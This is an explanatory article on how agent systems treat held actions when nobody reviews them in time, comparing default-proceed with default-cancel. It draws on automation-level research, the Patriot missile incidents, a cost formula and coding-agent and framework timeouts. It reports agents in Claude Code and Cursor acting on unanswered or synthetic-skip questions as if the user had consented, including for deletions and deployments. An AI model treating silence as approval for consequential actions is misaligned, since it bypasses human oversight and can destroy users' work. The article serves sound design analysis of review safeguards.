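# What happens to a held agent action when nobody reviews it: proceeding by default or cancelling by default

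## What can happen when a held action's waiting period runs out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying an invoice. Some systems pause certain actions after the agent prepares them and give a person a fixed time to review them. A paused action is called a *held action*, and the time for review is the *waiting period*.

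Sometimes nobody reviews a held action before its waiting period runs out, so whoever builds the system has to decide beforehand what happens then. The two obvious options are to run the action anyway or cancel it. This choice is older than AI agents. Engineers were describing both options in the 1970s, and some laws let a filing take effect unless the regulator objects, while others require the regulator to agree first.

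### One email at 18:00

Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a small manufacturer. At 18:00 it sees that a part is running low and drafts an email ordering 400 more from the usual supplier. The system holds the email for two hours. The only reviewer left at 17:45 and does not check her phone.

In one version of the system, the email goes out at 20:00. If the draft was right, the parts arrive on time and the hold did no harm. If the agent misread the stock sheet and wrote an order for 4,000 parts, the supplier receives that order two hours later than it would have without the hold.

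In the other version, the email expires at 20:00 without being sent. This stops a mistaken order for 4,000 without anyone acting, but it also stops a correct order for 400. If the reviewer finds the lapsed request in the morning, they send it again; otherwise, the factory runs out of the part the following week.

When the waiting period ends, the first version, *default-proceed*, runs an unreviewed action, and the second, *default-cancel*, lets it expire. Until 20:00, both versions work the same way and hold the draft email in the *pending queue* (the list of held actions awaiting a person's answer). A reviewer who had opened the email at 19:00 might not have been able to tell which version she was using.

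The system could also keep the email in the queue with no deadline until somebody reviews it, which is called an *open-ended hold*. Like default-cancel, this keeps a mistaken order from going out unreviewed, but the request goes out of date while it waits. A person who clears the queue three weeks later may approve an order at last month's price for parts that somebody has since bought elsewhere. Another option is *escalation*, in which the system passes the unanswered request to another reviewer, such as a night manager. This makes a review more likely, but the night manager may not answer either, and the system would then still have to send the email, cancel it or leave it in the queue.

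Default-cancel and the open-ended hold both depend on *affirmative release*, a person's explicit approval, without which the action does not run. Default-proceed does not.

A single setting can determine whether a held action proceeds or is cancelled when its waiting period runs out. Agno's *Confirmation Timeout Example*, a page from the documentation of a framework for building agents, shows a workflow that pauses before deleting old database records and gives a person ten seconds to confirm. The developer picks one of three settings for what happens if no one does: approve, skip or cancel. "Approve" is default-proceed, so the workflow deletes the records. "Skip" and "cancel" are both default-cancel for the deletion, but "skip" lets the workflow move on to its next step and write its report, while "cancel" ends the whole workflow.

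(The deadline in this example is also looser than it looks. Agno runs no timer in the background and checks whether time is up only when a program tries to resume the workflow. A deletion set to approve itself after ten seconds would stay paused until then, however long that took.)

### Levels 5 and 6 of an undersea robotics report

The best-known description of the two designs comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers could work together to run undersea vehicles with manipulator arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. Fully autonomous machines could not yet do this work, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for arrangements that would give some of the benefit of autonomy while keeping a person in control. They set out ten levels of automation, from a person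 doing everything to a computer doing everything.

Their table ran to three pages. Most later authors print a condensed list instead, and it is the condensed wording that people usually quote. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce it. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. The next two levels are these:

- Level 5: the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
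- Level 6: the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, so level 6 is the last level at which a person can still prevent the action. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for petroleum engineers, has a revised version of the scale in which the computer chooses an action and performs it "if human approves" at level 5 and "unless human disapproves" at level 6.

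Level 6 is exactly default-proceed. Level 5 matches default-cancel slightly less well because it has no time limit. At level 5, an action does not run if nobody responds, but the scale doesn't specify whether the request expires after two hours or stays in a queue forever, so default-cancel and the open-ended hold are both level 5. The scale has no level for escalation, since every level includes only one "human".

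According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), Sheridan and Verplank created the levels by assigning each of a handful of functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves", "tells") to the person or the computer. Under both designs for the purchasing email, the agent gets the options, selects one, and starts it. The agent needs a person's approval to go ahead at level 5 but not at level 6.

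The condensed list also dropped a stronger condition. In the fuller original wording, which Johnson and colleagues recover, the computer at level 6 "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed version gives the human only "a restricted time to veto". The 18:00 email satisfies the condensed version, since two hours is a restricted time. It is much harder to argue that it satisfies the original, because the only reviewer had gone home. Johnson and colleagues point out that the older phrase implies a person who is watching and assessing the computer's activity as it happens. They also note that the list of functions doesn't include "stop", even though stopping is the person's whole job at level 6.

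A real system with both levels built in is the Patriot, a US air-defence missile. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe its two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, which they call management by consent, an operator must approve each launch. In the automatic mode, management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and otherwise the missile goes. Crews typically leave the system in automatic. In the spring of 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back from a mission. Cummings and colleagues report the belief that these friendly-fire incidents came from problems in the automatic mode. Batteries close to one another produced false targets on the operators' screens, and 15 seconds was too short to sort out a false target or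 to establish by some other channel whether an aircraft was friendly. (It would be a mistake to blame the veto window for all of it. The Army also admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training and that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear.)

A useful account of waiting periods has to distinguish the Patriot operator's failure from the purchasing manager's. He is watching his screen but can't work out what it shows before the time is up. The purchasing manager would have spotted the 4,000 parts immediately, but she isn't there.

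The scale doesn't help anyone choose between levels 5 and 6. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, in O'Reilly's online library, presents it as a reply to the then common idea that a system was either automated or not, and notes that it was never intended in the original paper as guidance for design. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". There are also good reasons not to treat level 6 as just one more unit of automation than level 5. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the single scale "mind-limiting" and proposes measuring automation and human control separately. The purchasing agent illustrates his point fairly well, since it does the same work under both designs and only the control over it changes.

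A held action is a single decisive step, so one standard complaint against the scale does not apply to it. Johnson and colleagues object that researchers have stretched the scale to cover whole teams of people and machines, when its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step".

### When is cancelling the cheaper default?

Choosing between the designs requires knowing how often each goes wrong and how much harm results. Five quantities are enough for a first comparison.

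The *review rate*, r, is the share of held actions that a person looks at before the waiting period ends. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer stops. The absent manager has a review rate of zero, while the Patriot operator has a high review rate but a poor detection rate. Let b be the share of all held actions that are harmful, L the loss when a harmful action runs, and C the loss when a good action lapses. Assume for now that reviewers release every good action they see.

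Start with default-proceed. Good actions cost nothing, because they run whether or not anyone looks. A harmful action runs unless a person looks at it and also recognises the problem, and the probability of both is rd. So the expected loss per held action is

bL(1 − rd).

Under default-cancel, a harmful action runs only if a person looks at it and releases it by mistake, which has probability r(1 − d). But good actions now get lost too. Every good action that nobody opens expires, at a cost of C. The expected loss is

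bLr(1 − d) + (1 − b)C(1 − r).

Subtract the second expression from the first. The terms with d in them cancel, and what remains is

(1 − r)[bL − (1 − b)C].

The factor 1 − r is never negative, so the sign depends on the bracket alone. Default-cancel has the lower expected loss whenever bL is greater than (1 − b)C, or in other words whenever

L/C > (1 − b)/b.

Neither the review rate nor the detection rate appears in that condition, because the two designs differ only in how they treat actions that nobody reviewed. Once a person has reviewed an action, both designs run it if she releases it and drop it if she refuses. For the unreviewed actions, the designer chooses between running them all and dropping them all, and a reviewer's skill has no effect on actions she never saw. The review rate determines how many such actions there are, and so how much money depends on the choice. At r = 100%,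 the two designs give the same result.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, 1% of held actions are harmful. Reviewers look at 10% of held actions and catch 60% of the harmful ones they look at. A good action that lapses costs $5, roughly the price of someone noticing the lapse and sending the action again. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

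In a hypothetical example, 10,000 actions are held, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are good. Reviewers open 1,000 of them, including 10 harmful ones, and they stop 6 of those 10 and release the other 4 by mistake. The remaining 9,000 actions, 90 harmful and 8,910 good, reach the end of the waiting period unopened.

| | Default-proceed | Default-cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that run | 94 | 4 |
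| Good actions that lapse | 0 | 8,910 |
| Loss per held action if L = $100 | $0.94 | about $4.50 |
| Loss per held action if L = $5,000 | $47 | about $6.46 |

If each harmful action costs $100, default-cancel is worse by a factor of almost five, because it cancels thousands of good actions to prevent 90 harmful ones. If each harmful action costs $5,000, default-cancel is better by a factor of about seven. The break-even ratio (1 − b)/b is 99 here, so with C at $5 the two designs cost the same when L is $495.

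If the review rate rises from 10% to 50%, the loss at L = $5,000 is $35 for proceeding by default and about $12.48 for cancelling by default. Cancelling still has the lower loss, as it must under the formula, but the gap shrinks from about $40 to about $22 because the default applies to fewer actions.

How large L must be relative to C depends heavily on b, the share of actions that are harmful. If one action in ten is harmful, default-cancel is the better choice when L is more than 9 times C. If one in a thousand is harmful, L has to be more than 999 times C. A more reliable agent therefore makes default-proceed easier to defend, but only for actions whose worst outcome is bounded. Designers usually know less about b than about the other quantities, so it makes sense to try several values and see whether the answer changes.

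C also needs a careful estimate, because it is easy to assume that a lapse does little or no harm. In the supplier example, with b still at 1%, suppose that undoing a mistaken order for 4,000 parts costs $3,000. If a lapsed order only means that someone has to press "send" again the next morning, at a cost of $5, the ratio of L to C is 600 and the email should expire. If the lapse leaves the production line idle for an afternoon, at a cost of $2,000, the ratio is 1.5 and the email should go out. For the Patriot, C is the harm from failing to shoot down an incoming missile, which may be as great as the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If so, cancelling by default is better only if roughly half or more of the computer's proposed launches are wrong. That makes a default-proceed mode on a missile battery less strange than it first sounds, though it doesn't excuse a 15-second window.

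### How much the delay itself protects

In the default-proceed column, 94 of 100 harmful actions ran, each after the full waiting period or after a reviewer released it. Holding the actions stopped the other 6.

The 6% is the review rate multiplied by the detection rate (10% times 60%), and review is the only protection under default-proceed. The length of the waiting period isn't in the formula, so a longer wait helps only if it gives somebody a better chance to open the request (a higher r) or more time to understand it (a higher d). Holding the purchasing email for four hours instead of two would have moved the deadline from 20:00 to 22:00, which doesn't help a reviewer who comes back at 08:00, but a hold until 10:00 the next day might have helped a lot.

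Because the two rates multiply, a high one can't make up for a low one. A reviewer who catches every harmful action they see but opens only a tenth of the queue stops a tenth of the harmful actions. One who opens everything and catches 60% stops 60%. "Every action waits two hours for human review" is therefore close to meaningless as a description of a safeguard until somebody measures how many actions a person looks at and how often that person catches a bad one.

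Under default-cancel, the share of harmful actions that do not run is 1 − r(1 − d), or 96% in the example. Of the 96 stopped actions, 90 expired unopened and reviewers stopped the other 6, the same number as before.

With L at $5,000, raising the review rate from 10% to 50% nearly doubled the loss under default-cancel, from $6.46 to $12.48 per action. A reviewer who misses 40% of harmful actions releases more of them as she reviews more, and at $5,000 each, those errors cost more than she saves by rescuing good actions. In these invented conditions, letting every action lapse produces the smallest loss, $4.95 per action. When that happens, either the reviewers need a better way to spot bad actions or the agent should not be preparing actions of that kind, and changing the default would fix neither problem.

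### What the rule takes for granted

Some of the assumptions don't affect the comparison between the two designs. For example, real reviewers sometimes refuse good actions, but a wrong refusal does the same harm under both designs.

The formula assumes that opened and unopened actions are equally risky. If reviewers open the suspicious-looking requests first, the unopened ones are safer than average, and b should be the harmful share among those unopened actions. If that share is 0.2% instead of 1%, the break-even ratio is 499, and with C at $5, cancelling costs less than proceeding only when a harmful action costs more than about $2,500.

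There is no good reason to assume, as this comparison does, that r and d are the same under both designs. Under default-cancel, ignored requests leave work undone, so somebody will probably complain and people will open the queue more often. They may also get into the habit of approving whatever is in it. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. Under default-proceed, the work gets done regardless, and a reviewer can ignore the queue for weeks without any visible consequence. Kaber and Endsley regard people as ill-suited to observing a computer's actions and accepting or rejecting them, and research on approval prompts, pilots and drone operators gives further reason to think that both rates depend on the design.

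If the review and detection rates do change with the default, the break-even ratio changes too, in either direction. Suppose default-cancel raises the review rate from 10% to 80% but lowers the detection rate from 60% to 30%, while default-proceed stays where it was. Default-cancel is then cheaper once a harmful action costs more than about $261, well below the $495 of the simple rule. In the extreme case, people under default-cancel approve every request without reading it. The review rate is nominally 100%, but the detection rate is zero and all 100 harmful actions run. Only 94 run under default-proceed, because people there still read the few requests they review. Default-cancel is then the worse design at any value of L, including the very high values that were presumably the reason for choosing it.

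## Coding agents that continue when the user is silent: Devin, Jules and Claude Code

A coding agent writes and changes software for a user, who describes a task such as fixing a bug and then leaves the agent to read the code, edit files and run tests. Some of these jobs take hours, and people like to start them just before going home, so the agent may need a plan approved or a question answered while the user is away. Devin, from Cognition, and Jules, from Google, can proceed without a reply. Anthropic's Claude Code did much the same with unanswered questions for a few days in July 2026, until user complaints led Anthropic to reverse the change.

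### Devin's thirty seconds

At the start of a session, Devin searches the user's code, lists the files and open questions that seem relevant, and usually writes a detailed plan with code excerpts. According to *Interactive Planning*, a page in Cognition's documentation for Devin, the default setting is to wait only thirty seconds for feedback and then start work, even if the user hasn't replied. Users can change this in their settings.

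Thirty seconds is hopeless for reading a detailed plan, but the user doesn't have to finish reading in that time. The screen has a button labelled "Wait for my approval", and clicking it turns the thirty seconds into an open-ended hold. The user only has to decide within half a minute whether the plan deserves a proper look. That is much easier than the final judgement the Patriot operator had to reach. (The button is no use to somebody who started the job and went to lunch.)

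Cognition's *Devin 2.1* announcement (May 2025) describes a different rule. Devin had started rating its own confidence as green, yellow or red. It would now wait for approval when it was unsure about a plan, and otherwise proceed automatically and take feedback as it worked. Cognition also planned to retire the setting that controlled whether Devin proceeded on its own. Users who wanted a pause could tell Devin to wait, or save that as a standing preference.

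In July 2026, fourteen months after the announcement, the documentation still listed the thirty-second wait as the default and directed users to the setting. Thirty seconds is therefore the better guess at what Devin does now, but the documentation may be out of date, or Devin may combine the two rules by waiting thirty seconds on plans with a green rating and indefinitely on the others. Anyone whose plan needs checking is better off telling Devin at the outset to wait, which should work under either rule.

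The 2025 rule is attractive because it would have Devin hold the plans most likely to be wrong and let the rest through, instead of using one default for every plan. How well this works depends on how informative the ratings are. Cognition found that tasks with a green rating were twice as likely as those with a red one to end in a merged *pull request*, which is a proposed set of changes that someone has to accept, or merge, before it becomes part of the project. Cognition doesn't give the underlying rates, so "twice as likely" could mean 80% against 40%, or 30% against 15%.

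Self-rated confidence is also a poor guide to mistakes the agent doesn't notice. The purchasing agent had no reason to mark its order for 4,000 parts as doubtful, and a coding agent that has misunderstood a request may well give a green rating to its plan for the wrong feature.

### Jules and its critic

Jules also writes a plan before it writes any code. *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a page of Google's Jules documentation, describes how the user can open each step, ask for changes in a chat box and click to approve. If the user navigates away, a timer will "eventually" approve the plan. The page doesn't give the timer's length, so a user who leaves for a half-hour meeting can't tell whether they will return to a waiting plan or to finished code.

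In January 2026 Google added a second reviewer for plans like these (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Before Jules runs any code, an agent criticises and refines every plan that does not require human intervention. This resembles escalation to a night manager, except that the critic is a program and reviews every such plan, so its value depends on its detection rate.

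Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but gives no baseline and doesn't explain how it measured them. If the reduction is relative, as such figures usually are, the effect is modest. For example, if 20 tasks in 100 failed before, about 18 would fail now. The figure also doesn't measure harm, since a failed task may just be code that doesn't pass its tests, and a task may count as successful even when the code does something the user didn't want. The critic is probably better at preventing failed tests than unwanted results, because only the user knows what they meant to ask for.

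### What a bad plan costs

Devin and Jules each work in the cloud, on a separate machine with a copy of the user's code, which limits the risk of letting an unread plan go ahead. For Jules this is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If Jules deletes the wrong folder there, the user still has the original. The finished work comes back as a proposed change that becomes part of the project only when someone merges it, so this step requires affirmative release even though the plan did not.

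Suppose a developer starts a job at 17:55 and leaves before the plan is ready. Under default-proceed, she finds a pull request in the morning. If the plan was wrong, she has paid for some computing time and spends ten minutes reading code she then throws away. Under default-cancel, she finds no code, even if the plan was good, and has to start the job again. If a wasted run and a wasted night are about equally bad for her, proceeding is better under the break-even rule unless more than half the plans are bad.

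That reasoning covers only damage that stays on the agent's machine. An agent with a password for a live database can change customers' records hours before anybody opens the pull request, and rejecting the pull request won't undo those changes. The check at the merge also depends on the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who would have refused a three-line plan to replace the login system may find it harder to refuse 2,000 lines of code that already replace it and pass every test.

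### Claude Code's sixty seconds

Claude Code usually runs on the user's own computer and edits the files the user is working on, so its edits take effect immediately, without a merge.

Claude Code stops for a person in two ways. It uses a *permission prompt* to ask whether it may do something, such as delete files or run a command. It uses a *clarifying question* to ask how it should do something, such as which database to use for a new project, and offers a short list of options through a tool called AskUserQuestion. Anthropic describes the two separately in its guide for developers who build Claude into their own applications. In those applications, both pause the agent until the application returns an answer.

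A clarifying question delays every action that depends on the answer, but it isn't quite a held action itself, because the agent hasn't yet prepared a specific action for the user to accept or refuse. If the question times out and the work continues, the model may have to choose an option itself.

Anthropic had already been adjusting how often these questions reached the user. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a classifier checks commands in the background so that the user sees few prompts, but the mode had also been suppressing some clarifying questions. According to release notes reproduced in Matins (2026), an anonymous news brief, version 2.1.146 of 21 May 2026 stopped auto mode from suppressing questions that the user or a skill (a saved set of instructions) explicitly relies on.

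Version 2.1.198, in July, did the opposite. Claude Code closed any question left unanswered for 60 seconds and continued working. A blog post from that month, *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, describes the agent choosing for the user and continuing in what seemed to be an "away from keyboard" mode. Multi-part questions were a particular problem, according to nocode.tech. If a user answered the first part and then stepped away, Claude Code submitted the incomplete answer and the model guessed the rest.

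Anthropic hadn't announced the timer. By nocode.tech's count, the changelogs for 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 had thirty and twenty-four entries, and none of them mentioned it. Some users discovered it in the middle of their work. One described his experience on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion joined by Thariq, a developer on the Claude Code team. The user had turned to a second monitor to look up the answer to a question, and by the time he turned back, Claude Code had continued without his answer. He had been reviewing the question the whole time, but the idle timer responds to activity in the dialog, and he was reading product documentation on another screen.

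Users objected in issue 73125 on Claude Code's GitHub page, which received 384 thumbs-ups, according to nocode.tech. One workaround was to set the timeout variable to 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, which lengthened the wait from one minute to almost 25 days. By 4 July Anthropic had released version 2.1.200. According to the release notes, Claude Code no longer continues by default when a question goes unanswered, but users can turn on an idle timeout.

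### Who picks the answer when the timer runs out?

Accounts differ on how an answer is chosen when the timer runs out. Tsukuboshi (2026) writes in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the timer adopts the option pre-selected in the dialog, and warns that this may not be the option the user intended. The complaints about version 2.1.198 instead describe the model guessing.

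According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, when the time is up, Claude Code submits whatever options the user had already selected. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) adds that it can submit no selection at all, and that it doesn't fall back on the option marked "Recommended".

Both accounts are therefore partly right. If the user had chosen an option without submitting it, that option goes through. If the user had chosen nothing, the model gets no selection and has to decide for itself how to go on. The second case is the likelier one for somebody who walked away before the question appeared. (This is how the timer works now that it is optional. Version 2.1.198 may have differed in detail.)

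Submitting nothing is probably safer for an absent user than submitting the highlighted option. The model would have good reason to treat a submitted option as the user's decision, but after an empty answer it can still choose the cautious course.

### Questions that users relied on as a safety gate

Thariq, who had built AskUserQuestion, made the change. He said users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs, and he reported good feedback inside Anthropic. He apologised and accepted that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog.

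The critic who wrote the article under discussion recognized the problem Thariq was trying to solve, and replied to him describing a familiar experience of leaving what should have been an hours-long job and coming back to find that Claude had asked a question early on and done nothing since. Others liked the timer as it was. One argued that models are now good enough to proceed with an option they choose themselves and that the user can correct them afterwards, which makes it easier to run many agents at once.

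Thariq also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but recognised that some users had come to treat it as one. Several people in the discussion had done so. One had deliberately built points into his workflows where a human had to answer. Another called the feature a last net against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page. Users of Superpowers, a popular plugin for Claude Code, had a more ordinary problem. The plugin starts by asking many questions about what the product should do, and if they are skipped, the model has to invent the requirements.

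A commenter on the other side thought it unwise to let one's safety depend on Claude deciding to ask a question, and argued for limiting the agent's powers from outside. He is right that Claude's questions are a weak safeguard, because the model won't ask about a danger it doesn't detect. A user who runs Claude Code in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that keeps it away from passwords and most of the computer, is better protected than one who waits for questions. But the questions still catch some mistakes, and their weakness as a safeguard doesn't justify letting the agent continue after a minute without an answer.

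The missing announcement was a separate fault from the choice of default. Users who knew the agent would wait could leave a question unanswered to mean "not yet". After the update, Claude Code treated the same silence as approval, and users had no way of knowing. A notice in the changelog would at least have let them turn the timer off before leaving.

One commenter pointed out to Thariq that people outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs, which helps explain the good internal feedback. A team that keeps its agents in disposable environments would mostly notice the hours saved, but a wrong guess could do more damage for someone with a day's unsaved changes in the same folder. Users disagreed about how much more. One warned that Claude Code doesn't save a version of the files when it stops for an answer, so later edits could destroy work. Another had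 once deleted the wrong project and rebuilt it from the agent's conversation history. Neither saved versions nor conversation history would help much if the agent was changing settings on a remote server, which a third commenter considered the bigger risk.

### Why exempting permission prompts wasn't enough

According to nocode.tech, the timer applied only to AskUserQuestion, and tool permission prompts and plan approvals still waited for the user. At least one defender of the change relied on this distinction.

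In Anthropic's own examples, deleting files needs permission and choosing a database is a question. The distinction is less clear in use because the model writes the questions and the options. One participant in the discussion with Thariq separated the tool's questions into preferences, missing information and authorisation, and objected to giving them all the same timeout. A wrong guess about the colour of a button takes a minute to fix, but a wrong guess about the address of a test server could send test data to the wrong place. "Shall I replace the old customer table?" is a request for consent, which the model can't give on the user's behalf however well it guesses. Another user wanted the timer for overnight jobs but thought that anything irreversible should always wait for a person.

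The exemption did not protect some teams. As nocode.tech points out, they run Claude Code with the "dangerously skip permissions" option or approve certain commands in advance, including the ones that deploy software. Such a team's agent might ask whether to deploy to the test site or the live one, then pick the live site when nobody answers within a minute. Because the team has already approved the deployment command, no permission prompt appears, and the timer has removed the only chance for a person to intervene.

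### Refusing instead of waiting

Anthropic has since added another way to keep an unattended session moving. In November 2026, Claude Code handled silence as follows:

| What is waiting | What happens if nobody answers | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | It keeps waiting | Continue after 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes with whatever the user had selected |
| A permission prompt | It keeps waiting | Refuse at once and carry on with the task |
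| Certain other dialogs, such as those sent to a remote device | Claude Code cancels the dialog at a deadline and takes no action | The deadline |

The newest of these options is to refuse at once. Anthropic (2026) lists it in the changelog for 6 November as denyInsteadOfPrompting. It amounts to default-cancel with no waiting period. It also addresses the blocked jobs that led to the July timer, but does so by refusing the action that needed permission and letting the job continue without it. Agno's "skip" setting works the same way.

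Under this setting, actions still run if a rule or auto mode's classifier approves them. In auto mode, Claude Code ends the turn after 20 blocked or refused calls in a row, which should stop an agent from trying variations of a forbidden command all night.

Anthropic documents that the setting also takes AskUserQuestion away from the agent. The agent can no longer ask which database to use, for example, and presumably picks one. The setting therefore cancels every action that would need permission and leaves every matter of preference to the model. That is sensible for a user who will be away all night, as long as the risky decisions do come up as permission prompts.

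Only the user, or an organisation that manages the user's installation, can turn on the question timer or the refusal setting. If a project's own files could do so, a developer might download somebody else's project and find Claude Code answering its own questions.

Anthropic also made two related changes that month. Since 3 November, developers who attach their own checks to Claude Code have been able to specify that a check that crashes, and so returns no decision, blocks the action instead of letting it run. Since 9 November, when another program runs Claude Code and answers questions for the user, Claude Code has rejected any answer that contains an undocumented field called afkTimeoutMs. The name suggests an away-from-keyboard timer, so Anthropic appears to have removed an unofficial way to switch the old behaviour back on.

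### The timers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a question timer as well. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, traces it to autoResolutionMs, an optional field on a question. When the field is present, the program that displays the question may resolve it automatically after the number of milliseconds the field specifies. Users encountered the timer in Codex's Plan mode, where it ran for 60 seconds.

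Mercer's first remedy is a standing instruction telling Codex to leave the field out. This makes sense only if the model supplies the field, which would mean the agent sets the deadline for the person supervising it. It also works only if the model follows the instruction. His second remedy is more reliable. A small program deletes the field before the question reaches the screen, even if the model included it.

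In July, a participant in the discussion that Thariq joined complained that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, would not let users turn off the 60-second timeout. However, more of Codex's code is public than Claude Code's, and some customers had made their own versions that let them turn the timeout off.

By September the timer was easier to stop. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version in which a new question appears collapsed, with a countdown beside it that disappears when the user opens the question's editor or types in it. As with Devin's button, the user only has to notice the request in time, so the change doesn't help someone who is away. The man with the second monitor could have opened the question first and then read the documentation for as long as he needed.

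The same version of Codex disables the Submit and Skip buttons while the conversation is unavailable, which Vaughan notes prevents stale answers. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a similar problem in a June 2026 version of the code editor, which has a built-in agent. Questions time out while the user can still fill them in, so the model never receives the submitted answers and the chat stays stuck. The person who reported it asked Cursor either to deliver late answers or to tell the user clearly that they hadn't gone through. He also asked for a way to turn off the timeout, because some users would rather have the agent wait until they answer.

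Another user's report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes a more serious fault. When a question goes unanswered, the agent receives exactly the same text as when the user chooses to skip it. The delay varied from about 44 seconds to about three hours, regardless of whether the computer was asleep or in use. In one overnight session, the agent received a skip for a set of four questions after roughly 44 seconds, while the dialog was still on the screen. Agents treated the skip as consent and continued, and their questions can be about deleting files or migrating a database.

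Both reports come from users, and Cursor may have fixed either problem since. If the second report is accurate, the agent couldn't follow a cautious rule about unanswered questions even if it had one, because it couldn't tell whether a user had pressed "skip" to leave the choice to the agent or had never seen the question. Users can instruct the agent to treat every skip with suspicion, but then it will also hesitate when someone meant to skip.

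## How agent frameworks expire an unanswered request

Developers who build their own agents must decide what happens when a user doesn't answer, as Cognition, Google and Anthropic did for their coding agents. These developers often start from a *framework*, a library of ready-made parts for building agents, and several frameworks can hold a step until a deadline passes. Agno makes the choice unusually explicit with its on_timeout setting, which determines whether an unanswered step runs, is skipped or ends the workflow.

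### The life of a request in Agno

Suppose the purchasing agent is an Agno workflow in which one step drafts the email and the next sends it, and the developer requires confirmation before the second. When the workflow reaches the sending step, it pauses and creates a request with the step's name, a message for the reviewer and a deadline. According to Agno's *Human-in-the-Loop in Workflows*, a workflow with holds needs a database. The database stores the paused state, so the reviewer can answer hours later. The developer's own program shows the reviewer the request, perhaps with a countdown, and records whether she confirms or rejects it. The program then calls `continue_run`, which resumes the workflow.

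A held request in Agno waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a deadline. If nobody answers by the deadline, Agno applies the outcome set in on_timeout, which is "cancel" by default. Agno's *Timeout* recommends "approve" for low-risk steps where delay would cause problems, "skip" for optional steps and "cancel" for critical ones.

Agno's examples are less consistent than its advice. On the timeout page, an unanswered request to deploy to production is cancelled after two minutes, but in Agno's *HumanReview Config*, an unanswered request to approve a deployment goes through after five minutes. A developer who copies one of these examples could get either default.

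In Agno, a missed deadline also has a stronger effect by default than a rejection. If a reviewer rejects a step, Agno skips it and continues the workflow, but if she doesn't answer in time, Agno cancels the whole workflow.

Deadlines work only on ordinary steps, so a developer who sets a two-hour limit on the confirmation before a loop gets an open-ended hold and no error message. Workflows saved in an older format are a bigger worry, because Agno drops their hold settings when it loads them. It gives a warning but does not restore the approval gates, so the steps would presumably run without any hold.

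### Who watches the clock?

Because Agno has no background timer, nothing happens to the purchasing email at 20:00 unless some program calls continue_run. Agno's *HITL Timeout Example* leaves that call to the developer's own front end or API layer. If the countdown runs in a browser tab on the reviewer's laptop and she has closed the laptop, nothing makes the call.

With on_timeout set to "cancel", this does little harm. The order never goes out, although the request still appears to be waiting for an answer. With "approve", the factory gets the drawbacks of both designs. The order stays unsent all night, so the factory loses the speed it chose default-proceed for. If a colleague tidies up old runs three weeks later and resumes this one, the supplier then receives an outdated order for 4,000 parts that nobody has reviewed.

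A developer can prevent this with a scheduled program that resumes every overdue run. According to Kneo Agent's *Human in the loop*, that framework stores an expiry time with each paused request and supplies a clean-up job that looks for expired ones, but the operator decides how often to run the job. If it runs hourly, a two-hour wait can last nearly three hours. The job can fail the workflow, continue it or escalate the request, but escalating only marks the request and logs the event. The operator needs another system to find a second reviewer.

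Temporal, a platform for long-running processes that have to survive crashes, keeps the timer itself. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is an example program in which someone asks an agent to delete all test data from a production database. The agent waits five minutes by default, and if no decision arrives, it finishes with a timeout result and doesn't act. The deadline survives a restart, and the agent uses no computing power while it waits. (The example only logs a message where a real agent would delete something.)

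In other systems, the outcome depends on an "if" statement that the developer has to remember to write. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, can keep an approval waiting for months. The first example in its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* processes an expense claim after waiting up to seven days for approval, but doesn't check whether approval arrived. A later example with the same limit includes that check and stops with an error if there was no approval. If the wait returns nothing when time runs out, as the later example assumes, the first program would proceed by default and process a claim that nobody had approved.

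A software update can also change what happens to an unanswered request. Elastic's *Wait for input* describes two behaviours, probably from different versions of the product. In one, the waiting step has no time limit of its own, and in the other it fails after 72 hours without an answer.

### A state machine with one setting

A *state machine* is a program in which each item is in exactly one state at a time and can change state only in permitted ways. The one below handles a held action under either design, which the developer chooses by setting on_expiry to "proceed" or "cancel" when the hold begins.

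```
hold(action, wait, on_expiry):
    request.id        = a new unique number
    request.action    = an exact copy of the action
    request.deadline  = now + wait
    request.on_expiry = on_expiry
    request.state     = PENDING
    save the request and show it to a reviewer

settle(request, answer):    # a timer calls this with no answer
    in one indivisible step:
        if state is not PENDING:        return state
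        if answer is "refuse":          state = REFUSED
        else if deadline has passed:
            if on_expiry is "proceed":  state = RELEASED
            else:                       state = EXPIRED
        else if answer is "approve":    state = RELEASED
        else:                           return PENDING
    if state is RELEASED:  run(request)
    tell the agent the final state

run(request):
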